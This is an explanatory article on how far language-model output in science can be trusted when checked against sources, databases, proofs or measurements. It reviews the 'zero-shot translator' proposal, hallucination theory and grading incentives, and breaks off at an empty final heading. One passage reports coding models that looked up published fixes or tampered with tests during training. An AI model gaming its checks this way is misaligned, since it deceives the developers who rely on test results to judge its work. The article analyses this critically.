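# Can language models be trusted to tell the truth in science when their outputs are checked against ground truth?

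## What does it mean to check a language model against ground truth?

A language model is a program that predicts text, tuned by its developers to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers use them to search the literature, pull numbers out of papers, write analysis code and draft manuscripts. The models also produce false statements that read as fluently as the true ones, so scientists need a way to tell them apart. They usually check the output against ground truth, meaning the record, measurement or proof that settles whether it is correct. In 2023 the Oxford researchers Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell proposed making that check easy by giving the model verified facts and asking it only to change their form. How much a check can show depends on where the false statements come from and what the checker compares them with.

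### How training works

Developers begin by collecting a very large body of text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on one recent model, gives a figure of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, books, news and academic papers. During this first stage, pretraining, the program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then incurs a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and an optimisation procedure nudges the program's internal numbers so that the penalty would have been smaller. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the penalty for a text of $n$ tokens as

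$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the penalty. If it gave 0.01, the token adds about 4.6.

The formula does not refer to truth. A false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one, and no statement in the data carries a "true" or "false" label (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). A model picks up a good deal of knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text well, because much of what people write is correct. For example, a model that has learned the melting point of aspirin will predict chemistry papers better than one that has not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted in this way would still generate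 errors if every sentence in the training text were correct, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that it could learn.

The second stage, post-training, trains the text predictor to answer requests. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and the optimiser makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable, so the result depends on how answers are scored. Microsoft AI had annotators rate competing answers from 1 to 5 and trained a second model to predict their ratings, so that it could score answers no person had read. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has crowd workers choose between answers. This feedback rewards what annotators prefer, and an annotator can easily prefer a confident wrong answer when checking it would take an hour.

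Mathematics and programming allow a better check. Microsoft AI compared the model's final answer with an answer key or ran its code against tests. This does reward being right, but only in the final answer and only on questions whose answers can be checked. The company dropped the other questions from this part of the training.

Microsoft AI decided separately how to reward honesty on factual questions. It prepared reference answers and had a model judge (a language model that grades output) sort each response by whether it was correct and whether it sounded confident. Confident correct answers scored highest, and hedged correct ones scored somewhat lower. Declining to answer was neutral, and confident errors received the largest penalty. Another developer could choose different scores. If "I don't know" and wrong answers both score zero, guessing is the better policy, since even a blind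 guess at a birthday, in OpenAI's example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Neither predicting text nor tuning on feedback by itself requires a model to make true statements. Tuning rewards truth only as far as someone has supplied a way to recognise it, so the problem of finding a ground truth comes up well before any scientist uses the model.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

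Hallucination is the common name for content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the original did not support, even if it was true. As models grew more capable, the term came to include factual errors in general. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting it to errors that the model states with confidence, because a phrase like "I am not sure, but maybe" at least warns the reader.

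Two other words do more of the work here. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses faithfulness for agreement with the source supplied and factuality for agreement with the world. Suppose a chemist's notebook reads "Aspirin, recrystallised. Melting point 35 °C." The chemist saw 135 on the thermometer and dropped a digit. A model that has to turn the note into prose might write any of these sentences:

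| Sentence | Faithful to the note? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The recrystallised aspirin melted at 35 °C. | Yes | No |
| Aspirin is a common painkiller. | No, the note does not mention it | Yes |
| The recrystallised aspirin melted at 135 °C. | No | Yes |

A reader who checks the output against the notebook will accept the 35 °C and reject both the remark about painkillers and the 135 °C. A reader who checks it against a chemistry handbook will do the reverse.

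The silent correction should probably worry a scientist most, even though it seems helpful and happens to be right here. A sample that melts at the wrong temperature may be impure or may not be aspirin, and a model that replaces odd readings with expected ones removes the evidence that would have revealed the problem.

Liu and colleagues define hallucination relative to a chosen reference. The checker must name a reference $W$, which can be a document, a database, a simulator or a program, and a policy $P$ for which information takes precedence when two pieces conflict. The checker then splits the output into single claims and marks each one true, false or unknown given $W$ and $P$. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional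 and has no real address. That reply is an error if the reference is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

Under this definition, a claim that the reference neither supports nor contradicts is "unknown", so the remark about painkillers might not count as an error. That seems too lenient for a transformation task, where the model receives the facts and should only change their form without adding anything. Splitting a text into claims also needs care. "The drug works" and "the drug probably works" are different claims, as Liu and colleagues insist, and a checker who treats them as the same will miss a kind of error that matters a great deal in scientific writing.

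### Where the model sits in the work

Scientific work with documents and data involves several steps in sequence, and a model can do one or more of them. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes a program that screens papers, then extracts, synthesises and analyses information from them. One of its uses is finding papers that contain density data for silicate glasses. To learn how density varies with composition, someone has to read the literature and pick out the relevant papers, extract the densities and compositions, convert them to common units in a single table, analyse the table (usually with code) and write up the result.

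How much of this work the model does varies a lot. For data extraction, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) proposes that experts specify what counts as evidence, models cross-check repeated extractions, and researchers settle the disputed cases. The most automated systems are the "AI scientists" surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), which generate the idea, write and run the code, analyse the results and draft the manuscript in one loop.

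Position in the chain matters because each link's output becomes the next link's source. If the model reads a density of 2.20 g/cm³ in a paper but enters 2.02 in a table, an accurate plot of the table will repeat the error, and so will an accurate paragraph about the plot. A reviewer who compares the paragraph with the table will find nothing wrong, and can catch the error only by checking the original paper. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) advises researchers to treat a synthesis written by AI as a list of claims to verify rather than as a draft. In a long chain, researchers have to check those claims against the original articles, not against the model's intermediate notes.

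### Four kinds of ground truth

The most readily available thing to check an output against is the source supplied to the model. A person, a program or a model judge can compare the two. An output that passes is faithful, meaning that it contains what the source contains and adds nothing. It can still be wrong if the source is wrong, so it helps to start from verified input, which is material that someone has confirmed is correct before the model receives it. When the output paraphrases the source, the checker also has to judge whether the meaning is the same.

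An external database lets the checker go beyond the source. A librarian or a simple lookup program can confirm that a cited article exists, that a gene has the name given, or that a compound's melting point matches the handbook. A pass shows that the output agrees with an entry some curator made. It does not show that the cited article supports the sentence citing it, or that the handbook's value for pure aspirin describes the sample on the bench. Databases have gaps, so a missing entry proves little. They also contain mistakes, and Microsoft AI assumed that its own answer keys did too. When its strongest solver rarely reached the listed answer, a judge compared that answer with the one the solver usually gave, without knowing which was which. The company threw out the question if the judge preferred the solver's answer.

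A computer can check proofs and programs. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formally written proof, and if it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Program tests establish much less, because a pass shows only that the code gave the expected results on the cases tested. It may not even show that the model solved the problem. Microsoft AI describes coding models that searched a project's version history for the published fix or tampered with the tests, so its engineers had to scrub the histories and restore the test files before grading.

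The last resort for checking most claims about nature is a new measurement. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in research, gives the example of a catalyst that a program has ranked as promising, which someone still has to make and measure in the laboratory. An experimenter or a laboratory robot does the check with an instrument, and a pass shows that the world behaved as the claim predicted, on that occasion and within the instrument's error. A measurement can establish things that no document or database yet contains. But it is slow, because cell lines take time to grow however fast the model is, and someone has to interpret the reading. A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic compounds, reported making dozens of them, and Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny focused on whether it had identified its products correctly.

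Ding and colleagues also rank these signals by strength, with formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and another model's opinion near the bottom. The ranking is sensible, but the stronger checks do not apply to every question. Lean, a formal verifier, cannot measure the weight of a glass, and the strongest checks are mostly unavailable for testing whether a summary matches its source. Some work has no ground truth of any kind, a point Issues in Science and Technology (2026) makes about many research tasks. For example, there is none for whether a review gives a fair picture of a field, or whether a hypothesis deserves two years of someone's time.

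### Errors made and errors that survive

"Can the output be trusted once someone has checked it?" therefore contains two questions. One is how often the model errs. The other is how many of its errors survive the check, and that depends on the detection rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer or an automatic check finds. If a model gets a share $e$ of items wrong and the check finds a share $d$ of those errors, then $e(1-d)$ of all items are still wrong afterwards, provided that someone corrects every error found and introduces no new ones. (Whether a low figure would justify trusting the model, or only relying on the whole procedure, is a further question.)

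Suppose a model extracts 1,000 densities and gets 5% of them wrong, making 50 errors. A reviewer with a detection rate of 80% finds 40 of them and misses 10. The reviewer may also have a false alarm rate, the share of correct values wrongly flagged. At 10%, the reviewer looks up another 95 values unnecessarily, which takes time and may tempt them to flag less.

The detection rate depends on the check and the kind of error. Comparison with the notebook never catches the chemist's dropped digit, however careful the reader. The rate may also change when the model improves. Suppose a newer model gets only 1% of the densities wrong, and the reviewer, who now seldom sees a mistake, reads faster and catches 30% of the errors. The model makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the finished table still has seven wrong values, down from ten.

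## Why might restricting models to verified inputs keep their output true?

In *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023), a three-page comment in Nature Human Behaviour, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose giving a large language model (LLM) the facts and having it convert them into another form. A model that receives the facts has fewer chances to get them wrong, and a checker who holds the same facts has something short and definite to compare the output with, so fewer errors should survive the check. In machine translation, "zero-shot translation" means translating between two languages that the system never saw paired in training. Mittelstadt and colleagues extend the term to any change of form, as long as the user chooses the material and nobody trained the model for that particular job.

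### The steps of the argument

They wrote the comment as continuous prose, but the argument comes apart into five steps:

1. Developers build language models to produce plausible and helpful text, and nothing in the design requires that text to be true.
2. The errors that do most harm in science are subtle ones in a confident tone, because they convince experts as well as laypeople.
3. If a user gives the model vetted facts and asks only for a change of form, the user can check that the facts are correct and that the output agrees with them.
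4. An output that agrees with correct facts is itself correct.
5. So scientists can use language models and keep their statements true, provided that they use them only in this way.

Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the fourth step unstated, though the conclusion needs it. Their case for the first step rests on the two stages of training, neither of which by itself requires true statements. They add that users who see a model get easily checked facts right become less inclined to question its answers on harder matters. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz still held the basic view three years later, explaining AI's mistakes by saying that "it wasn't designed to get it right" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*).

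The claim about subtle errors also has later support from Li, Yi and Chen (2025), who argue that fluent text that fits its context can contain distortions that ordinary accuracy checks miss. A chemist would notice an invented element at once, but might well miss the error in a sentence saying that a treatment works "in patients" when the trial enrolled only men over sixty.

These are reasons for a scientist to want a check, but they don't show that the check would work. They even give some reason to doubt it, because an error subtle enough to get past an expert might also get past the same expert with the source in hand. The argument assumes that comparing a text with a page of facts is much easier than comparing it with everything the expert knows about the subject. That seems true for a name or a number, but it is less clear for a change of emphasis.

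### An example from data protection law

The comment's one worked example concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on how organisations may handle personal data. On 1 October 2023, Mittelstadt and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 two prompts. In one, they simply asked for a summary of the law, and the reply included the false claim that an organisation needs explicit consent to process someone's data. The error is easy to miss because consent is one of the legal grounds for processing, but an organisation needs only one ground, and a contract or a legal obligation can also serve.

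For the other prompt, they listed vetted facts, including the legal grounds in guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, and asked ChatGPT to turn the list into a two-paragraph summary. This time the reply presented consent as one ground among many.

One prompt of each kind illustrates the claim but is too little to test it. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so on a second try the open question might have produced a correct summary and the list a faulty one. The list also contained the fact that the open answer got wrong. The comment quotes only the passages about consent, so readers cannot tell whether the second summary had errors elsewhere. A test would need many prompts of both kinds, each run several times, and a lawyer checking every claim without knowing which kind of prompt had produced it.

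The example does show clearly how the comparison is supposed to work. Someone with the list beside the text can see in seconds that "needs explicit consent" is wrong, without having studied law.

### The uses they recommend

Laboratories tend to acquire equipment piece by piece, so data from one machine rarely fits the next, and someone has to reformat or retype it. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this work "data plumbing" and consider it especially well suited to language models, since it changes only the layout of the information. They also suggest using language models to expand bullet points into prose for a report, turn data into code that draws a particular graph, and rewrite text in plain language for the public.

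These jobs carry different risks of error. When a model moves 500 readings from one file layout to another, a short program can compare every value before and after. Plotting code may be safer still if it reads the numbers from the data file, because the values then never pass through the model and the checker has only twenty lines of code to read. Prose is harder to check. If the notes read "Heated to 80 °C. Turned blue," a model joining them into a fluent sentence might write "and then" or "which caused," but the notes don't show whether the heating caused the color change. Plain-language rewriting is riskier still, because it deliberately leaves out detail, some of which may have been needed to make the original true.

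Others doubt that a language model is the right tool even for these jobs. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, in their part of *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), describe language models as models of how word forms are distributed, not of the information a reader gets from the words. They think such models are unlikely to do better than other technologies at finding, doing or communicating science. For a fixed file conversion they are probably right, since an ordinary script does the same thing every time. Mittelstadt and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that people still do much of the work of moving and reformatting data by hand, because the requirements keep changing and automating it is never quite worth the effort.

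The word "translation" can also be applied too broadly. In late 2023 the head of the Harvard Library Innovation Lab likewise described many uses of language models as translation problems, including turning an X-ray into a diagnosis. The diagnosis isn't written in the X-ray, so the model has to add medical knowledge, and someone without that knowledge can't check the diagnosis by comparing it with the image. A workable limit might be to call a task transformation only if a competent reader could derive every claim in the output from the input alone. By that standard, summarizing the list of legal grounds is a transformation task, but diagnosing from an X-ray is not.

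### A strong sentence and its concessions

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that "zero-shot translation can ensure LLMs tell the truth". This is hard to reconcile with what they concede earlier in the same comment: that the method is not "a silver bullet", that successful translation relies on knowledge of the world, and that false information can enter the output even when the task seems well defined. If false information can enter, the task alone cannot ensure that the output is true. Any assurance has to come from the person who checks the output, and only to the extent that this person finds the errors.

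The same authors make milder claims elsewhere. Their press release, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* (2023), says that the method "makes it easier to check" that the output is correct and consistent with the input. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), which proposes a legal duty for developers to make their models truthful, presents zero-shot translation as a technique "to minimize hallucinations". It also lists inaccurate summaries of referenced text among the failings of systems that look documents up before answering. Both of the milder claims are defensible, and they are the ones worth keeping.

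The evidence for the concession about false content is fairly thin. The accepted manuscript cites *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016). That team trained a system on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then had it translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish. It scored 21.6 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation overlaps with a reference translation, against 31.5 for a system trained directly on that pair. Translation quality was lower, but the team did not count invented facts, and their system was a dedicated translator built before chatbots became widespread.

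A separate caveat is that models asked to use an obscure programming library may call functions that do not exist. Mittelstadt and colleagues' remedy is to include the library's documentation in the prompt. The evidence for the caveat comes from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023). They put 517 questions from a programming forum to ChatGPT, found errors in 52% of the answers, and noticed that it often made functions up. The answers were correct for 55% of the most viewed questions and 42% of the least viewed, which is consistent with the worry about obscure libraries. But these were open questions with no documentation supplied, so the results show how ChatGPT performs when it is not restricted to verified inputs.

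The concession is still sound, and later work supports it more directly. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) divides language models' hallucinations in translation into two main classes, one of which, "source detachment", includes inventing information that is not in the source. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* warns that a model given source material to summarise may still draw on other patterns it has learned and introduce errors. How often this happens depends a good deal on the model and the task.

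### When does a true input give a true output?

If the input is true and every claim in the output follows from it, then the output is true. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask the user to confirm that the output is "consistent with the input", but a claim can be consistent with the input without following from it. An invented maximum fine is consistent with a list of legal grounds, just as the remark about painkillers was consistent with the chemist's note. Mittelstadt and colleagues also want the user to look for new information, which is the right test.

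The input has to be true when it is verified, as the chemist's melting point of 35 °C showed, and still be true when the model uses it. Legislators amend laws and regulators revise guidance, so a list vetted in October 2023 may be wrong today.

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, if the list of facts it draws on leaves something out. Suppose the user's notes on the GDPR mention only that consent is a legal ground for processing data. A faithful summary will contain that one fact, and many readers will conclude that consent is always necessary, which is the same mistake ChatGPT made without any list. Wachter and colleagues treat it as a separate failing when text is strictly correct but lacks the context a reader needs to interpret it.

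Next, the model has to receive the facts and use them. A file may fail to load, or a conversion tool may scramble a table. Even when everything arrives, models have difficulty using details from the middle of long passages, according to *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*. A model may also produce text when its input is missing. At a conference in Buenos Aires, the head of the Harvard Library Innovation Lab left a speech-to-text program running during the breaks between talks, and it turned the background noise into text that nobody had spoken. A user who doesn't know the input is missing may have no reason to suspect the output.

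The last condition is that the change of form preserves truth. A single word can make the output false, as when the true statement "an organisation may rely on consent" becomes "an organisation must rely on consent". Translation between languages carries the same risk. When the head of the Harvard lab used ChatGPT to translate conference slides into Spanish, it rendered "patron", meaning a library user, as "mecenas", a patron of the arts.

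Some translations can be tested automatically. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) used a model to translate verified English mathematics and science problems into Armenian, choosing problems whose answers a machine could check. If a solver works the translated problem and still gets the known answer, the translation has probably kept everything that mattered. A model judge rated the meaning as preserved in all the sampled items that passed this test, and in 92.7% of the items that the solver was too limited to confirm. These are not exact error rates, because the judge can also make mistakes. Most scientific prose has no answer to recompute, so someone has to compare the translation with the source.

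### How small errors add up

A model can meet these conditions for nearly every claim and still produce a faulty text. Suppose that each claim has probability $p$ of being right, and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that a text of $n$ claims contains no error is

$$p^n$$

At 99% accuracy per claim, a text with 50 claims is free of error with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. At 99.9% accuracy, that probability rises to about 95%, which may be good enough for a report. It is not good enough for copying a table of 1,000 values, because the whole table would be correct only about 37% of the time.

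Checking helps a great deal. If a reviewer finds and corrects 80% of the errors, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.8%, and about 90% of the 50-claim texts have no errors. The other 10% or so still have at least one error after review.

Real errors are seldom independent. A model that misreads a column heading will get every value in the column wrong. Suppose that the 50 claims come in ten groups of five, and each group is entirely right or entirely wrong. The average stays at half an error per text, but now about 90% of texts have no errors and each of the rest has at least five. This helps a checker, because five related mistakes are easier to notice than one. The 60% figure therefore illustrates how fast reliability falls with length, but is not a forecast for any particular text.

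### What the rule gives up

A scientist who follows the rule strictly cannot ask a model which papers to read or what might explain a strange result, because the answer would contain facts they did not supply. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the method "undoubtedly restricts LLMs as knowledge generators", but they think avoiding the risk justifies the loss.

The restriction to verified inputs does not have to be so strict. It protects science by making outputs checkable, and supplying the facts is only one way to do that. If a model suggests a paper, a researcher can find and read it, after which its contents are vetted material. A mathematician can let a model propose any proof and have a proof assistant check the steps. The restriction makes most sense where no such check exists or the user is unlikely to do it.

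A more awkward objection is the work involved. Someone has to vet the facts, and then someone has to compare the output with them. *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* points out that a researcher can quickly look up a citation or run a piece of code, but checking the summary of an article or the transcript of a meeting may take long enough to tempt people to skip it. Wachter and colleagues similarly note that generating a summary is quick and easy, while finding its errors takes expertise, time and willingness.

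Suppose that vetting a fact takes two minutes, checking it in the output takes one, and writing it up by hand takes two. Using the model then takes three minutes per fact, one more than writing by hand. But if the same vetted list is used for a leaflet, a web page, a set of slides and a report, the vetting comes to half a minute per fact for each text, and the total of a minute and a half is less than writing by hand takes. The model saves even more time when the facts are already vetted, as with a researcher's own notes or the readings from a calibrated instrument. Most of the uses in the 2023 comment are of this kind, so the objection doesn't apply to them, though it still applies to, say, a review of 200 unfamiliar papers.

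Finally, the comment describes the models of 2023. It calls them incapable of genuinely expressing uncertainty, and its one example comes from ChatGPT 3.5. Some developers, including Microsoft AI, have since begun to penalise confident errors. Its authors also softened their premise in 2024, when Wachter and colleagues wrote that models trained under truth-relevant constraints are "not fully 'unconcerned with truth'".

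The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models still gave misinformation when it asked them about false claims circulating online, in some cases after it had published articles on those claims. Users also cannot yet rely on a measure of how unsure a model is. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a new method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling for estimating how uncertainty in a network's internal numbers affects some of its predictions, but adds that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

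The argument for restricting models to verified inputs requires only that a model sometimes errs and that the user cannot tell when from the text alone. Both are still true, so the argument does not depend on its strongest claims about how models work. But as models answer open questions more accurately and usefully, a scientist who refuses to ask a model such questions avoids fewer errors and misses out on more useful answers.

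## Why do models add or change facts when the source is in front of them?

When a language model is asked to copy or rephrase a user's notes, it still predicts one token after another, as it does for any other task. Its predictions depend on both the notes and what it learned in training. The notes usually have the stronger effect, which is why supplying them helps, but in several situations training has the stronger effect.

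### Learned knowledge against the supplied text

The chemist's notebook gives aspirin's melting point as 35 °C, but most of the text a model trained on gives it as about 135 °C, so a model rewriting the note has evidence for both numbers. Changing the number goes beyond the rewrite the chemist asked for, even when 135 is the better guess about the sample. Suppose that one note in 200 drops the first digit of a temperature, while one aspirin sample in 10,000 really melts at 35 °C. A dropped digit is then 50 times as likely as a true reading of 35, which makes 135 the better guess.

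The learned value is right here, but in other cases it may be wrong, because training text contains mistakes and models repeat some of them, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Models are probably more likely to misreport a paper that overturns a common belief, since nearly everything written earlier supports that belief.

Models can also fill gaps in a source out of habits learned in training. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes models that mention ravioli, whiskey and women called Roseanne when prompted in Arabic. A model turning an Egyptian trial into a patient leaflet might similarly add dietary examples from the wrong country.

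Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models follow the conditions stated in a prompt when learned associations favour a different answer. In one example, a customer must choose between walking and driving to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there to get washed. The team built 500 everyday questions like this, each with one option that a common association makes tempting but that breaks a condition in the prompt. Gemini got 18 wrong (3.6%), GPT 44 (8.8%), Claude 81 (16.2%) and DeepSeek 182 (36.4%).

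Another 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a model has to decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, and the mention of relativity makes it more likely to answer Einstein. In one version of the test, eight combinations of model and reasoning setting got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. Models made many of these errors even when they had correctly answered separate questions about the facts involved, so a lack of knowledge alone does not explain them.

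Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account. In simplified notation, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{tempting answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \cdot \frac{c_s}{c_*}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ are the frequencies of the tempting and the correct association in the training text, and $c_s$ and $c_*$ measure how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the tempting association is much more frequent, the tempting answer wins. However, the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the result. The experiments are better evidence.

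Neither set of questions is a transformation task. Hu and colleagues made the wrong options tempting, and the model had to combine facts to reach the answer. A source that states "35 °C" gives the model much more to go on, so I would not expect the same error rates when a model rewrites a note, and they may well be far lower. Two findings still carry over: a model can follow a habit instead of a plainly stated condition, and models differ tenfold in how often they do this.

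### Long inputs and long reasoning

A model can also confuse similar facts within a source. A trial report might give the fall in blood pressure for two groups of patients at three time points, for both the upper and lower readings. That makes twelve numbers in very similar sentences. A model asked for the fall in the upper reading in the treated group at 24 weeks has to pick one of the twelve. A wrong pick is hard to catch because a checker who searches the report for the number will find it.

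Models lose details from the middle of long passages, and these can include a condition on the result. If a report restricts its findings to men over sixty on page 4 and gives the result on page 30, a summary may include the result but omit the restriction.

Reasoning models also write out working before they answer, and each new line depends partly on the lines before it. Suppose the source reads "three of the 18 samples cracked, all from batch B". In its working, the model might shorten this to "cracking in batch B", then refer to "the batch that cracked", and finally answer that batch B failed. Each change is small, but the source doesn't give the size of batch B, and most of it may have been fine. Kalai and colleagues list a related effect, "snowballing", among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed.

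Step-by-step working can also make a model more faithful to its source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, goes through the word letter by letter and reliably gets 1. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as single letters. Catalogue numbers and gene sequences also arrive in chunks, so copying them may be harder than it looks. R1's working helps because each step uses the original word, whereas each step in the batch B example uses only the previous step.

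### A lower bound on errors

None of this settles whether such errors are avoidable. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues describes when a model trained only to predict text must make errors, and people often cite such results as proof that hallucination will never go away.

An earlier version of the theory, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, does not account for a source. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, explains that the earlier version covers only text generated without a prompt and counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the kind of document the model trained on. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 theorem adds prompts.

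It divides the plausible responses to a prompt into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model responds with an error. Now use the same model as a classifier that answers "is this response valid?" It faces a test in which half the items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and it accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it classifies wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

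$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

When there are many prompts, $|V|$ is the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and $|E|$ is the smallest number of errors for any one prompt. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability that a response from the model lies above the threshold and the probability that a response from the training distribution does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because, if these probabilities differed, scaling the model's probabilities for responses above the threshold up or down would improve its predictions.

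The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. It can accept an error, but only if the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. Each accepted error therefore adds at least that much to the model's error rate. The classifier can also reject valid responses. A good part of the training distribution then lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model has to put about as much probability there. The $|V|$ valid responses can take up only a little of that probability, at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid responses and errors each make up half the test.

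The bound can be strong, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose every question asks for the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, and the model must give a date. The best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. By the inequality, the model's error rate is then at least $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a blind guess at a birthday is wrong.

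Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule uses the share of facts seen once to estimate how many the text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

### Does the bound apply to rewriting?

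In a transformation task, the prompt contains the source. The valid responses are faithful rewrites of it, and the errors are plausible texts that add or change something. If the model separates valid responses from errors perfectly, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is zero. The other terms only subtract, so the inequality allows an error rate of zero. If the model misclassifies 1% of the test items, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is at most 2%. A source that makes validity easy to judge therefore removes the statistical pressure that makes birthday errors unavoidable.

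Whether a model reproduces a fact faithfully depends on whether its own probabilities favour the faithful version, not on how easily a reader could spot an error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in a word it had been given, though a child could count them correctly. A model can likewise change a melting point even when a chemist would notice the change at a glance.

A model can also make any number of errors when the lower bound is zero. The bound is weakest for prose, because a paragraph has many faithful rewrites. If there were half as many faithful versions as unfaithful ones, the middle term would subtract 0.5, and the bound would not imply any errors even for a model that misclassified a quarter of the test. The bound is strongest for short answers with one right value and many wrong ones.

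Scientists mostly use models after post-training, when $\delta$ may no longer be small. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. They say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. A program that looked up answers in a table, used a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be nearly useless for writing a report, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out a model that declines to answer when it should.

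### Why a guess beats "I cannot tell"

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for models so often answering when they should decline. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", even a blind guess at a birthday improves the expected score. They found this right-or-wrong grading in nine of ten widely used language model tests. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a decent answer with an invented detail.

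Their remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $q$ then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.5, and one that is 30% likely to be right has an expected score of −6. Microsoft AI's scoring of factual answers, with its large penalty for confident errors, goes in this direction.

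The same incentive can apply when the model has a source. Suppose a researcher asks for the densities of 40 glasses from a set of papers, and one paper omits the density, so the faithful entry is "Not reported". If the developer's grader compared tables with an answer key during training and gave no credit for blanks, the model would have learned to enter a typical value, such as 2.5 g/cm³, which looks like the other 39.

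This argument establishes which behaviour scores best, but not how many real errors come from grading. Individual cases are hard to attribute. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who works on AI in health care, describes how a chatbot added a nonexistent reference to a journal commentary he had asked it to polish. Topaz knew about hallucinations and had checked the citations, but it was the journal's editor who queried this one. Polishing requires no new facts, so nothing was missing from the input. Perhaps the model added a reference because finished commentaries tend to have one at that point, a pattern it could have learned from the training text or from people's ratings.

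### Tasks that only look like transformations

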